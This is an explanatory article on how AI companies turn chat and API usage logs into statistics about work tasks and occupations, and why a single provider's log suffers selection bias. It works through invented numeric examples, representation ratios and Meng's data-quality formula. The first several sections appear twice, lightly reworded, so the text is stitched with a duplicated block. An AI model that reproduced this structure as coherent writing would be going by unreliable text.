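# Selection bias in measuring the economic uses of AI from one provider's usage logs

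## How do AI companies turn usage logs into statistics about work?

A usage log is an AI provider's record of the conversations, messages or programmatic requests its models handled. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published statistics from their logs. The basic figure is the task share, the percentage of logged uses that a company assigns to a given work task. Economists use task shares to describe AI's role in the economy and to estimate its effects on jobs.

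Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first figures in February 2025. Deep Ganguli, head of its societal impacts team, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company takes about a million conversations from a seven-day period and keeps those about work. Anthropic hoped other companies would release similar figures, and they have.

Each company sees only its own traffic and usually publishes figures on only part of it. People reach a model through several channels, such as a consumer chat app, a coding tool or the API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. A task's share of the published usage therefore depends both on what people use AI for and on who chose that provider and channel. How much this matters depends on what the share is meant to measure.

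### Occupations, tasks and codes

To turn a chat into a labour statistic, a company needs a list of what workers do. All four use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft study, counts roughly 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks, each worded for a particular job. O*NET groups the tasks into about 2,000 "detailed" work activities that cut across jobs, then into 332 Intermediate Work Activities (IWAs), and finally into 41 very broad activities such as "Getting Information".

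Anthropic and Google classify chats by the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, while Microsoft and OpenAI use O*NET's broader intermediate work activities (IWAs). O*NET lists each task under one occupation, so researchers can match a task directly to an occupation. They can't do this with an IWA, because many occupations can share it, but they can group the same activity together whether it happens in a law office or a hospital.

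Occupations also carry a code from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US statistical agencies share. The code for customer service representatives is 43-4051, and its first two digits place them in office and administrative support, one of 22 civilian major groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wage data by SOC code, so a researcher can compare an occupation's share of chats with its share of jobs.

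### One chat, followed through

In an invented chat, the owner of a small furniture workshop in Ohio pastes in an email from a customer whose table arrived scratched, and asks for an apologetic reply offering a partial refund. In her second message she asks for a shorter version, and in her third she asks how to polish a scratch out of oiled oak.

Companies first filter the logs for privacy. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information before any other processing. A classifier then decides whether the chat concerns work. OpenAI's published prompt for this step tells a language model to read the user's last message in the context of the earlier ones and answer 1 or 0. The prompt gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce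 pimples?" as an example of something else. The workshop owner's chat counts as work, although her third message might look like a question about home repair if read alone.

Google next has a Gemini model summarise the chat, and the pipeline discards the full text. Software groups the summary with similar ones from other users, and a model writes a label for the whole cluster. A classifier then matches that label, rather than the owner's own words, to an occupation and an O*NET task.

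Anthropic's original method gave each conversation one task label. Its analysis tool, Clio, uses Claude to read chats so that staff don't have to. Clio arranges the nearly 20,000 possible labels into a tree. It then works down from broad groups to narrow ones until it reaches the task that fits best, as Handa, Tamkin and colleagues explain in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* The furniture chat would probably be labeled as resolving customers' service or billing complaints, and the question about oak would not be recorded. Handa and colleagues also tried assigning several tasks to a conversation, and found very similar results overall.

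Microsoft's researchers keep every activity that fits a conversation. In their pipeline, GPT-4o first summarises the user's goal and the AI's action separately, each in the style of an O*NET activity, and rewords each summary four times. A second model ranks all 332 IWA titles by how close they are in meaning to these summaries and rewordings. GPT-4o then goes down the ranking in batches of twenty and judges whether each title matches. An average conversation matches about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. Tomlinson and colleagues divide the conversation equally among its matches on each side, so if the owner's goals match three IWAs, each receives a third of a conversation. Separating the two sides matters because in 40 percent of conversations they have no activity in common. In this example, the owner is handling a complaint while the AI is writing and explaining.

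OpenAI samples an even smaller unit, the individual message. Any of the three messages in the owner's chat could be selected, and if the third were, the data would show woodworking instead of customer service. Long conversations also carry more weight in a count of messages than in a count of conversations, even if both companies have the same users.

Then comes the occupation. With O*NET tasks this is a lookup: the complaint task belongs to customer service representatives, so the chat counts towards 43-4051. The owner is not a customer service representative, and nothing in the statistic depends on her being one. Handa and colleagues make the same point about questions on nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better. "Use in tasks associated with an occupation" is an accurate description of these figures. "Use by members of an occupation" is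 not, and the two get confused all the time. (The labels are also uncertain in themselves, since even human raters often disagree about which one fits.)

Finally, the company divides the number of uses assigned to the task by the number of uses in the sample and publishes the result. The choice of denominator can change the figure a lot. Work makes up 14 percent of conversational use in Google's data, so a work task that accounts for 1 percent of all conversations accounts for about 7 percent of work-related ones. OpenAI publishes IWA shares for both all US messages and work-related US messages.

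Another privacy step before publication removes rare tasks. Iscenko and colleagues discard any cluster with fewer than 10 users. Handa and colleagues kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. According to the documentation for its first release, OpenAI instead pools rare IWAs into an "other" category and adds random noise to its counts. The noise puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone could learn about one message from the published tables, and the company sets the amount based on the largest change a single message could make across all the tables. With 100,000 messages a month worldwide, the noise matters little for a broad topic but more for a small slice, such as one topic in one US state.

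The cut-off for excluding rare tasks can greatly change an estimate. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated how much Claude could add to US productivity growth by summing time savings over tasks. It got 1.8 percentage points a year when it counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in a sample of a million conversations. Including every task that met the privacy minimum of 15 observations would have given roughly 5 points, because the sum would have covered many more tasks. Anthropic chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. That is a defensible way to keep the two reports consistent, but it doesn't establish which number is closer to the truth.

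### From shares to exposure scores

Task shares are also used to calculate exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, or how much of it people already use AI for. Older scores relied on experts or language models to predict whether AI could do each task. With usage logs, scores can be based on what people use AI to do.

Tomlinson and colleagues, for example, calculate an "AI applicability score" for each occupation. For each intermediate work activity (IWA) in the occupation, they multiply the activity's importance to that occupation by the rate at which Copilot completed the user's task and by the activity's scope, which is the fraction of conversations in which the AI could handle at least a moderate part of it. They then add up the products, leaving out any activity with less than 0.05 percent of usage. An activity with an importance of 0.3, a completion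 rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5 adds 0.12 to the score. They calculate one score from user goals and another from AI actions, adjusting the second for physical work, and usually average the two.

The 0.05 percent rule gives activities above the line no extra weight for being more popular. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that this reduces the distortion from having data only on consumers. I think they are right, though the argument has limits.

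## How do AI companies turn usage logs into statistics about work?

A usage log is an AI company's record of the conversations, messages or programmatic requests its models handled. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published statistics from their logs. The basic figure is the task share, the percentage of logged uses that a company assigns to a given work task. Economists use task shares to describe AI's role in the economy and to estimate its effects on jobs.

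Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first figures in February 2025. Deep Ganguli, who leads its societal impacts team, explained in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the company took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work. Other companies have since released similar figures, as Anthropic hoped they would.

Each company sees only its own traffic and usually publishes figures on only part of it. People reach a model through several channels, such as a consumer chat app, a coding tool or the API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. A task's share of the published usage therefore reflects both what people use AI for and who chose that provider and channel. How much this matters depends on what the share is meant to measure.

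### Occupations, tasks and codes

To turn a chat into a labour statistic, a company needs a list of what workers do. All four use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the Microsoft study, counts roughly 1,000 occupations and 19,000 tasks, each worded for a particular job. The tasks are grouped into about 2,000 "detailed" work activities that cut across jobs, then into 332 Intermediate Work Activities (IWAs), and finally into 41 very broad activities such as "Getting Information".

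Anthropic and Google classify chats by task, while Microsoft and OpenAI classify them by intermediate work activity (IWA). O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, lists each task under one occupation, so classifying a chat by task also links it to an occupation. An IWA doesn't identify an occupation, but it lets researchers group the same activity together whether it happens in a law office or a hospital.

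Each occupation also has a code from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which US statistical agencies share. The code for customer service representatives is 43-4051, and its first two digits place them in office and administrative support, one of 22 civilian major groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment and wages by SOC code, so a researcher can compare an occupation's share of chats with its share of jobs.

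### One chat, followed through

In a hypothetical chat, the owner of a small furniture workshop in Ohio pastes in an email from a customer whose table arrived scratched, and asks for an apologetic reply offering a partial refund. In her second message she asks for a shorter version, and in her third she asks how to polish a scratch out of oiled oak.

Companies first filter the logs for privacy. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes software that removes contact details, financial records, government identifiers and health information before any other processing. A classifier then decides whether the chat concerns work. OpenAI has published its prompt for this step, which tells a language model to read the user's last message in the context of the earlier ones and answer 1 or 0. The prompt gives "rewrite this HR complaint" as its example of work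 and "does ice reduce pimples?" as its example of something else. The workshop owner's chat would be classified as work, although her third message, read alone, might look like a question about home repair.

Google next has a Gemini model summarise the chat, and the pipeline discards the full text. Software groups the summary with similar ones from other users, and a model writes a label for the whole cluster. A classifier then matches that label, rather than any one user's words, to an occupation and an O*NET task.

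Anthropic's first study, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, assigned each conversation to one task. Anthropic's analysis tool, Clio, uses Claude to read the chats so that staff don't have to. Because there are nearly 20,000 possible tasks, Clio arranges them into a tree and works down from broad groups to narrow ones until it reaches the task that fits best. The furniture chat would probably be assigned to resolving customers' service or billing complaints, and the question about oak would not be counted. Handa and colleagues also tried assigning several tasks to a conversation, and found very similar results overall.

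Microsoft's researchers keep every activity that matches a conversation. In their pipeline, GPT-4o first summarises the user's goal and the AI's action separately, each in the style of an O*NET activity, and adds four rewordings of each summary. A second model ranks all 332 IWA titles by how close they are in meaning to these descriptions. GPT-4o then goes down the ranking in batches of twenty and marks whether each one matches. An average conversation matches about three activities on the user's side and six on the AI's. Tomlinson and colleagues divide the conversation equally among the matches on each side, so if the owner's goals match three IWAs, each receives a third of a conversation. Separating the two sides matters because they have no activities in common in 40 percent of conversations. In this example, the owner is handling a complaint while the AI is writing and explaining.

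OpenAI samples a smaller unit still, the individual message. The owner's chat therefore has three chances of being selected, and if the third message were drawn, woodworking would enter the data instead of customer service. Long conversations weigh more in a count of messages than in a count of conversations, so two companies with exactly the same users could report different statistics.

Then comes the occupation. With O*NET tasks this is a lookup: the complaint task belongs to customer service representatives, so the chat counts towards 43-4051. The owner is not a customer service representative, and nothing in the statistic depends on her being one. Handa and colleagues make the same point about questions on nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want advice on their own diet. "Use in tasks associated with an occupation" is an accurate description of these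 figures. "Use by members of an occupation" is not. (The labels are also uncertain in themselves, since even human raters often disagree about which one fits.)

Finally, the company divides the number of uses assigned to the task by the number of uses in the sample and publishes the result. The choice of denominator can change the figure a lot. Work makes up 14 percent of conversational use in Google's data, so a work task that accounts for 1 percent of all conversations accounts for about 7 percent of work-related ones. OpenAI publishes IWA shares for all US messages and for work-related US messages.

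Before publication, companies take one more privacy step, which mostly affects rare tasks. Iscenko and colleagues discarded any cluster with fewer than 10 users. Handa and colleagues kept only tasks with at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. According to the documentation for its first release, OpenAI instead pools rare IWAs into an "other" category and adds random noise to its counts, which mathematically limits how much anybody could learn about one message from the published tables. It sets the amount of noise according to the largest change that a single message could make across all the tables. The precision of the published figures depends on how finely the data are divided. A worldwide topic share is based on 100,000 messages a month, but a topic share for one US state is based on far fewer.

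The cut-off for excluding rare tasks can change an estimate substantially. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic estimated how much AI could add to US productivity growth by summing time savings over tasks. It got 1.8 percentage points a year when it counted only tasks with at least 200 observations in a sample of a million conversations. Including every task that met the privacy minimum of 15 observations would have given roughly 5 points, because many more tasks would have entered the sum. Anthropic chose the higher cut-off because it reproduced an earlier estimate from a smaller sample. That is a defensible way to keep the two reports consistent, but it doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

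### From shares to exposure scores

Task shares are also used to calculate exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, or how much of it people already seem to use AI for. For many earlier scores, people or language models predicted whether AI could do each task. Logs allow scores based on behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, compares "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude's logs, with "theoretical exposure", the share a language model could in principle do.

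To calculate Microsoft's "AI applicability score" for an occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues multiply each IWA's importance to that occupation by the rate at which Copilot completed the user's task and by the fraction of conversations in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. They then add up the products, leaving out any activity with less than 0.05 percent of usage. An activity with an importance weight of 0.3, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope fraction of 0.5 adds 0.12 to the score. They calculate one score from user goals and another from AI actions, adjust the second for physical work, and usually average the two.

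Once an activity passes the 0.05 percent threshold, greater popularity doesn't raise the score further. Tomlinson and colleagues argue that this reduces the distortion from having only consumer data, and it probably does. But an activity for which people mostly use another product can still fall below the threshold, and then it adds nothing to the score, however well AI performs it.

### The four programmes

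The scope of these datasets changes between releases, so interpreting a figure requires knowing its date as well as the company it came from. Anthropic's Economic Index began with individual users of the chat app. Anthropic (2025) added API traffic in September 2025. The June 2026 edition replaces the seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling and reports on Claude Code, a coding agent, and Cowork, an agent for other long tasks. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update.

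OpenAI's Signals, a regular data release that began in February 2026, reuses the classification prompts of *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. The first version's data ended in December 2025. The current version, 3.0, is dated 26 October 2026 and extends the data to September (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Anyone may reuse it with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *Download data and methodology*, 2026). Google's ATLAS is at version 1.0, from July 2026. Microsoft's revised paper cites ATLAS, but it still analyses conversations from 2024.

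| Programme | Period | Unit | Channels included | Left out | Privacy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, first study: Handa and colleagues | Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | Conversation | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Team, Enterprise, API | At least 15 conversations and 5 accounts per task |
| Economic Index, latest: Anthropic | April and May 2026 | Conversation or API record | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, direct API | API traffic routed through other companies | Publishes aggregates only |
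| Signals v3.0: OpenAI | July 2024 to Sept 2026 | Message | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Enterprise accounts, Codex (coding agent) | Noise in counts, rare IWAs pooled (v1.0 rules) |
| Copilot study: Tomlinson and colleagues | 1 Jan to 30 Sept 2024 | Conversation | Bing Copilot, free consumer chatbot, US only | Other Microsoft products, other countries | Scrubbed text, publishes aggregates only |
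| ATLAS v1.0: Iscenko and colleagues | 6 to 19 April 2026 | Interaction (14.65 million) | Gemini app, AI Mode in search, unpaid API | Paid API, Workspace, Antigravity and others | At least 10 users per cluster |

Business use is the most obvious gap. OpenAI publishes separate Enterprise Signals for organisations, and warns that the individual data "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". Google gives a similar warning about ATLAS, and its gap may be hard to close. InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026), relaying Axios, reported that Google keeps no logs for Gemini Enterprise and Workspace, so its economists could not include them.

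The unit being counted can also differ, even between one company's products. Anthropic (2026) noted in its March report that Claude Code splits programming work into many small API calls, each of which gets its own task label. An hour of debugging may be one conversation in the chat app but dozens of records spread over several tasks in Claude Code, so switching products changes the task shares even if the programmer is doing the same work.

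### What logs do better than other sources

Despite these gaps, logs have an advantage over surveys and expert predictions because they record what people did with AI. A survey respondent has to remember what she used AI for last week and decide whether it counted, and an expert predicting which jobs AI will affect has to imagine how people will use it.

Usage logs are large enough to show fine detail. ATLAS covers more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks, and for most of those tasks, a survey of a few thousand workers would include almost nobody who does them. Logs can also show how use varies by day and hour. Anthropic found that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the eve of the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that requests for recipes peak around 6 p.m. at 2.3 times their average.

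Companies can also publish these statistics quickly. OpenAI released its figures for September 2026 before the end of October. In the report that launched Signals, OpenAI (2026) argued that AI adoption is growing faster than the systems governments built to measure the economy can track. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the speed of its own releases supports the argument.

Logs don't record what happens after the chat. Nobody at Anthropic or Google can tell whether a workshop owner sent the reply a chatbot drafted for her, or whether it saved her any time. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a handful of labs hold the data on real use. Outside researchers can rely on the analyses those labs choose to publish or turn to public collections of chats, which skew towards casual use.

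### Target populations and selection bias

The target population is the group that a statistic should describe, such as all AI use at work or all workers. Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the observed cases and that population. Collecting more of the same kind of data reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but it does not reduce selection bias.

Suppose people use AI 1,000 times at work, 200 of them for coding, so coding's true share is 20 percent. One provider handles half of the coding uses and an eighth of everything else. Its log then contains 100 coding uses and 100 others, so the provider reports a coding share of 50 percent. Every chat in the log is real and every label may be correct, but the share is too high because the provider handles a larger fraction of coding uses than of other uses. With the same fractions, a log a thousand times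 larger would still give 50 percent.

In general, the size of the error follows a simple formula:

*observed share − true share = covariance between "appears in this log" and "is this task" ÷ fraction of all uses in the log*

In the example, the covariance is 0.06 and the log holds 0.2 of all uses, so the error is 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. When a provider's users bring it the same mix of tasks as everyone else, the covariance is zero, and even a tiny provider's log gives the right share, apart from sampling error. Otherwise, a small log risks a larger error than one that holds nearly all uses.

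Researchers already deal with selection inside their own logs. Microsoft had two samples of about 100,000 conversations each, one drawn uniformly and one drawn only from conversations in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Because people who click are unusual, as are the conversations that prompt them to click, Tomlinson and colleagues used the second sample only for its ratings and did most of their analysis on the first.

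Users also select the tasks that appear in the logs. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude's success rates in real conversations with results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks. Users bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so its success rate in the logs can overstate how well it would do on all the tasks they might have brought.

Whether any of this makes a published task share wrong depends on the question the share is used to answer. A log is close to a direct measure of what one provider's users do, at least for the channels and dates it covers. Shares can change from one date to another. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, which Anthropic attributes partly to students being on winter break.

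Using one company's log to describe what all AI users do is a bigger step. The log omits people who use only rival products, as well as the chats that the company's own users have on those products. The figure therefore holds only if the missing uses resemble the logged ones. The four companies' published results differ, which is at least a reason to doubt that resemblance.

Measuring how AI is used across the workforce is harder still, because the target population includes workers who use no AI, and the thing to count is people rather than uses. A hundred chats about bookkeeping could come from one accountant or from a hundred. ATLAS records use in occupations that together make up just above 88 percent of US employment, but an occupation enters that total once ATLAS finds any use in its tasks, even if most people in it have never opened Gemini. Iscenko and colleagues also report that in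 the median occupation with any use, AI turns up in 21 percent of the tasks. InternetUA reported this figure as the average worker using AI for 21 percent of tasks, which is a claim about individual workers that the Gemini logs cannot support.

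## Why does one provider's log misstate what people use AI for?

The number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is and how much back-and-forth it takes, as well as on how many people use AI for it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, combine these influences in an identity:

*chats on a task = prevalence × adoption rate × chat intensity*

Prevalence is the task's share of all work in the economy. The adoption rate is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it. Chat intensity is the number of chats it takes to help with one instance of the task. (Strictly, the right-hand side also needs the total amount of work as a multiplier, but that is the same for every task and drops out of the shares.)

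Dividing by the total number of chats gives the task share. The total cancels out of the ratio between two shares, which leaves:

*share of task 1 ÷ share of task 2 = (prevalence 1 ÷ prevalence 2) × (adoption 1 ÷ adoption 2) × (intensity 1 ÷ intensity 2)*

The ratio of two task shares equals the ratio of their adoption rates only if the tasks are equally common and take the same number of chats, or if the differences in these two factors cancel out exactly.

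Suppose scheduling makes up 10 percent of all work and debugging 2 percent. Of the workers who schedule, 20 percent use AI for it, and of those who debug, 60 percent do. Each scheduling task takes one chat, and each bug takes five. Debugging then generates three times as many chats as scheduling. This matches the threefold difference in adoption only by coincidence, because debugging is a fifth as common but takes five times as many chats. If a better model needed only two chats per bug, debugging would generate just 1.2 times as many chats as scheduling, although the same people were still using AI for the same work.

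A task that workers are less likely to use AI for can still account for more of total AI use if more workers do it. Bick and colleagues' Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a repeated US online labour survey, asks workers which of their tasks they use generative AI for. About 45 percent of respondents who edit written materials use AI to do so, against 34 percent of those who direct an organisation's operations. Yet directing operations accounts for 4.1 percent of all AI-assisted tasks in the survey, and editing for 0.1 percent. O*NET lists directing operations in occupations that employ 43 percent of workers, and editing in occupations that employ 2.4 percent.

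How much a task counts in a usage log depends partly on the product and on what the company counts. According to Anthropic's June report, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat app or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. A count of messages would therefore give the typical post written in the chat app or Cowork 13 times the weight of the typical post written in Claude Code.

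Even a log of every chat in the economy would not be enough to estimate AI's effect on productivity. Bick and colleagues show that, if chat intensity is the same for every task, the aggregate gain is the overall adoption rate (the share of all work that AI assists) multiplied by the average gain per task, with each task weighted by its share of chats. The adoption rate can't be calculated from chats alone. If AI assists 10 percent of work in one country and 40 percent in another, their task shares could be identical while the productivity gain is four times as large in the second.

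### Letting the mix differ by provider

No provider has the complete log. The terms in the identity differ between providers because their users may work in different occupations, do different tasks within the same occupation, or adopt AI at different rates. The blog posts show that chat intensity can differ too.

People in the same occupation can use AI differently. Anthropic linked answers from a survey of Claude users to their usage, and women made up only 12 percent of the linked sample. The share of sessions that were in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower for women than for men, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation. A provider whose users had the same jobs but included more women might therefore log a different mix of tasks.

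For a given way of counting, the combined effect of these differences comes down to two fractions:

*provider's task share = true task share × (fraction of the task's uses that the provider handles ÷ fraction of all uses that the provider handles)*

The share in the log is correct when the two fractions are equal. Suppose people use AI 1,000 times, 200 for coding, 400 for writing and 400 for looking things up. Most of these uses go to two providers.

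| Task | All uses | Provider A | Provider B | Elsewhere | True share | Share in A's log | Share in B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 67% | 10% |
| Writing | 400 | 40 | 280 | 80 | 40% | 22% | 48% |
| Looking things up | 400 | 20 | 240 | 140 | 40% | 11% | 41% |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 580 | 240 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Provider A handles 60 percent of coding but only 18 percent of all uses, so its log multiplies coding's share by 3.3. Provider B handles 30 percent of coding and 58 percent of all uses, so its log roughly halves the share. An economist with only A's data would conclude that AI is mainly a programming tool, and one with only B's data would conclude that programming is a sideline. (Adding the two logs together gives 24 percent, which is much closer.)

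B handles 58 percent of all uses, but its log still badly misstates the share that is coding. Its figure for looking things up is nearly right because B handles 60 percent of those uses, close to its overall share. The same log can be accurate for one task and misleading for another, so asking whether a provider's data are representative makes little sense without specifying the task.

A provider's log can be more reliable for trends than for levels. A handles 60 percent of coding and 7.5 percent of everything else, so the odds of coding in its log are eight times the true odds. If coding grew from 20 to 30 percent of all AI use and A's fractions stayed the same, coding in A's log would rise from 67 to 77 percent. The log would still overstate coding's share, but it would correctly show an increase.

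A provider's share of each kind of AI use changes over time. Anthropic reports that Claude's early adopters were highly technical and that its most recent users bring it lower-wage tasks. Such a shift could reduce coding's share of Claude's log even while coding's share of all AI use was growing.

### The representation ratio

Nobody has a count of all AI uses to put in the table's second column, so researchers often compare logs with employment statistics instead. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) divides an occupation's share of a provider's conversations by its share of employment. This representation ratio equals one when the occupation appears in the log in proportion to its size.

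In Anthropic's data for February 2026, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 32.3 percent of conversations in the Claude chat app. These occupations make up 3.4 percent of US jobs, so their representation ratio is 9.5. Food preparation and serving occupations make up 8.8 percent of jobs, and their tasks accounted for 0.7 percent of conversations, a ratio of 0.08.

A high ratio is not in itself evidence of selection bias, because programmers may use AI more than other workers whichever provider they choose. The ratio is the product of two others:

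*representation ratio = (share of all AI use ÷ share of employment) × (share of the provider's use ÷ share of all AI use)*

The left-hand factor describes AI, and the right-hand factor describes the provider. A researcher with one log and a table of employment can calculate only their product. If programmers held 4 percent of jobs in the invented example, and coding were the only task assigned to them, their representation ratio would be about 17 at provider A and 2.6 at provider B. Programming would look overrepresented in B's log, even though coding's share of that log is only about half its share of AI use overall.

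The ratio also counts tasks rather than people. Managers hold about 7 percent of US jobs but made up 23 percent of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, so they were over-represented about threefold. Management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of Claude sessions, so management looks under-represented when measured by sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, which is plausible, though managers may also have been more willing than others to answer the survey.

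A log can be skewed even when the ratio is exactly one. Lawyers could make up the right proportion of a provider's users but use it only for emails and never for contracts. Yin and Ogut include this kind of selection as a separate term in their framework, but they cannot measure it because no representative data exist on how much time workers spend on each O*NET task.

### What a log leaves out

The largest group missing from every log is people who use no AI. In the May 2026 wave of the RPS, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, so more than half did not. The absence of nonusers matters only when a statistic is supposed to describe workers rather than AI use. A task that 1,000 people do, 10 percent of them with AI, can generate the same 100 chats as a task that 125 people do, 80 percent of them with AI. A log would show the same amount of use for both tasks, even though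 the adoption rate is eight times as high for the second. Bick and colleagues also find that only 2.8 percent of detailed tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent. For nearly all work tasks, at least half of the people who do the task don't use AI for it, so no provider's log records their work on it.

Each log also omits what people do with rival providers' AI, even when the provider has a very large user base. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and Iscenko and colleagues report that Google's AI Mode had over a billion monthly users in May 2026 and the Gemini app over 900 million. Some of these are the same people. Using several providers, often for different tasks, is called multi-homing. If someone codes with one provider and drafts letters with another, they appear in each log to use AI for only one of those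 tasks.

Companies introduce further selection bias when they leave some channels out of the data they release. Bick and colleagues point out that the first OpenAI and Anthropic studies excluded people with employer accounts, who may differ systematically from people with personal accounts. PPC Land explains in *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* that Anthropic's API figures also omit Claude use through platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. Google's economists could count paid Gemini API requests by country but had no access to their contents.

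Omitting a channel can change which occupations appear to use AI heavily. In the February 2026 Claude data, Yin and Ogut's figures imply a representation ratio of 2.3 for education and library occupations in the chat app and 0.5 in the API. For office and administrative support, the ratios are 0.8 in the chat app and 1.5 in the API. A researcher with only the chat data would find teachers' tasks over-represented and clerks' tasks under-represented, while one with only the API data would find the opposite.

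The sampling dates also affect the results. About 35 percent of Claude's chat and Cowork conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends, so a sample with an extra weekend would contain a smaller share of work conversations. Iscenko and colleagues found that questions about government services and civic obligations were almost twenty times as common as the time people spend on those activities would predict. Some of that excess may be seasonal, because the two weeks ATLAS covered included the US tax deadline.

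A provider's logs also miss the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without creating a central log. A hospital or law firm might do this because its documents are confidential, so there is no reason to expect the missing uses to resemble the logged ones. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company may keep records, but the model's developer doesn't receive them. Even if AI providers published data on every channel they run, this use would still be missing. Asking people is one of the few ways to learn about it.

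Finally, logs count uses, so heavy users count more. If one of ten office workers has 91 chats about code in a week and the other nine have one chat each about writing, coding makes up 91 percent of the chats, but only one worker in ten uses AI for it. The 91 percent is correct if the target population is AI uses, but it is a poor measure of what the typical worker uses AI for.

This is a realistic concern because some people use AI for many more tasks than others who do the same work. When Bick and colleagues predicted whether a worker uses AI for a given task, the task alone explained 11 percent of the variation, and the task and the worker's identity together explained 44 percent. In a survey where workers reported doing 4.7 tasks on average, current users who already used AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users.

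A company can limit the weight of its heaviest users. When Anthropic linked its survey to usage data, it sampled at most 20 sessions per person. It also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions to reduce noise. Excluding these light users is reasonable for studying how regular users behave, but it makes the sample even less like the general workforce.

### Why more data from the same provider doesn't help

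Suppose people in the invented example use AI ten times as often, in the same way as before. Provider A now receives 1,200 coding uses, 400 writing uses and 200 lookups. Coding still makes up 67 percent of its log (1,200 of 1,800 uses). The 95 percent margin of error, which allows only for chance in sampling, shrinks from about 7 percentage points to about 2. The estimate is more precise but still 47 points too high. To get closer to the true 20 percent, A would have to attract the writing and lookups that now go elsewhere.

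The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out why size is so little help after an agency asked him whether to trust a 5 percent survey or an administrative dataset covering 80 percent of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

*error = data quality × data quantity × problem difficulty*

*error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ*

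Data quality is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. For a task share, it is the correlation, across all AI uses, between whether a use is in the log and whether it is the task in question. It is zero when a use's chance of entering the log doesn't depend on its task. Data quantity depends on f, the fraction of all uses in the log, and falls to zero as f approaches one. Problem difficulty is σ, the standard deviation of what is being measured. For a task such as coding, with true share p, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), so it is zero if every use is coding or none is.

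The formula is the covariance formula for selection bias with its parts separated. It is exact however records got into the log, but it assumes the labels are correct. A chat filed under the wrong task creates a different kind of error.

For provider A, ρ is 0.55, the quantity factor is 2.13 and σ is 0.4. Their product is 0.47, which is the 47-point error. For provider B, the product is −0.28 × 0.85 × 0.4, or about −10 points. Multiplying everybody's use by ten changes none of these numbers, because the formula includes the number of records only as a fraction of the population.

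Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps ρ extremely small. In a simple random sample, ρ is typically about one divided by the square root of the population size, so it shrinks as the population grows. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where a spoonful is enough if the cook has stirred the pot, however big the pot is. When people select themselves into the data, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows.

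A slight skew can make a huge log less accurate than a small random sample. Suppose people use AI a billion times in a month, with 20 percent of uses for coding, and one provider logs 11 percent of the coding uses and 9.75 percent of the rest, or 100 million uses in total. Coding accounts for 22 million of these, or 22 percent, which is 2 points too high. The conventional margin of error would be less than a hundredth of a point.

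A random sample of just 1,000 uses would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and would land closer to the truth than the log nearly nine times out of ten. To express such comparisons, Meng calculates an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would have the same average squared error. For large populations it is approximately:

*effective sample size = (f ÷ (1 − f)) × (1 ÷ ρ²)*

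Here f is 0.1 and ρ is one sixtieth, so the 100 million records give an estimate as accurate as a random sample of 400. By the same formula, provider B's 580 records are as accurate as a random sample of about 17. Provider A's 180 records have a larger typical error than a single AI use picked at random, which could only give an estimate of 0 or 100 percent.

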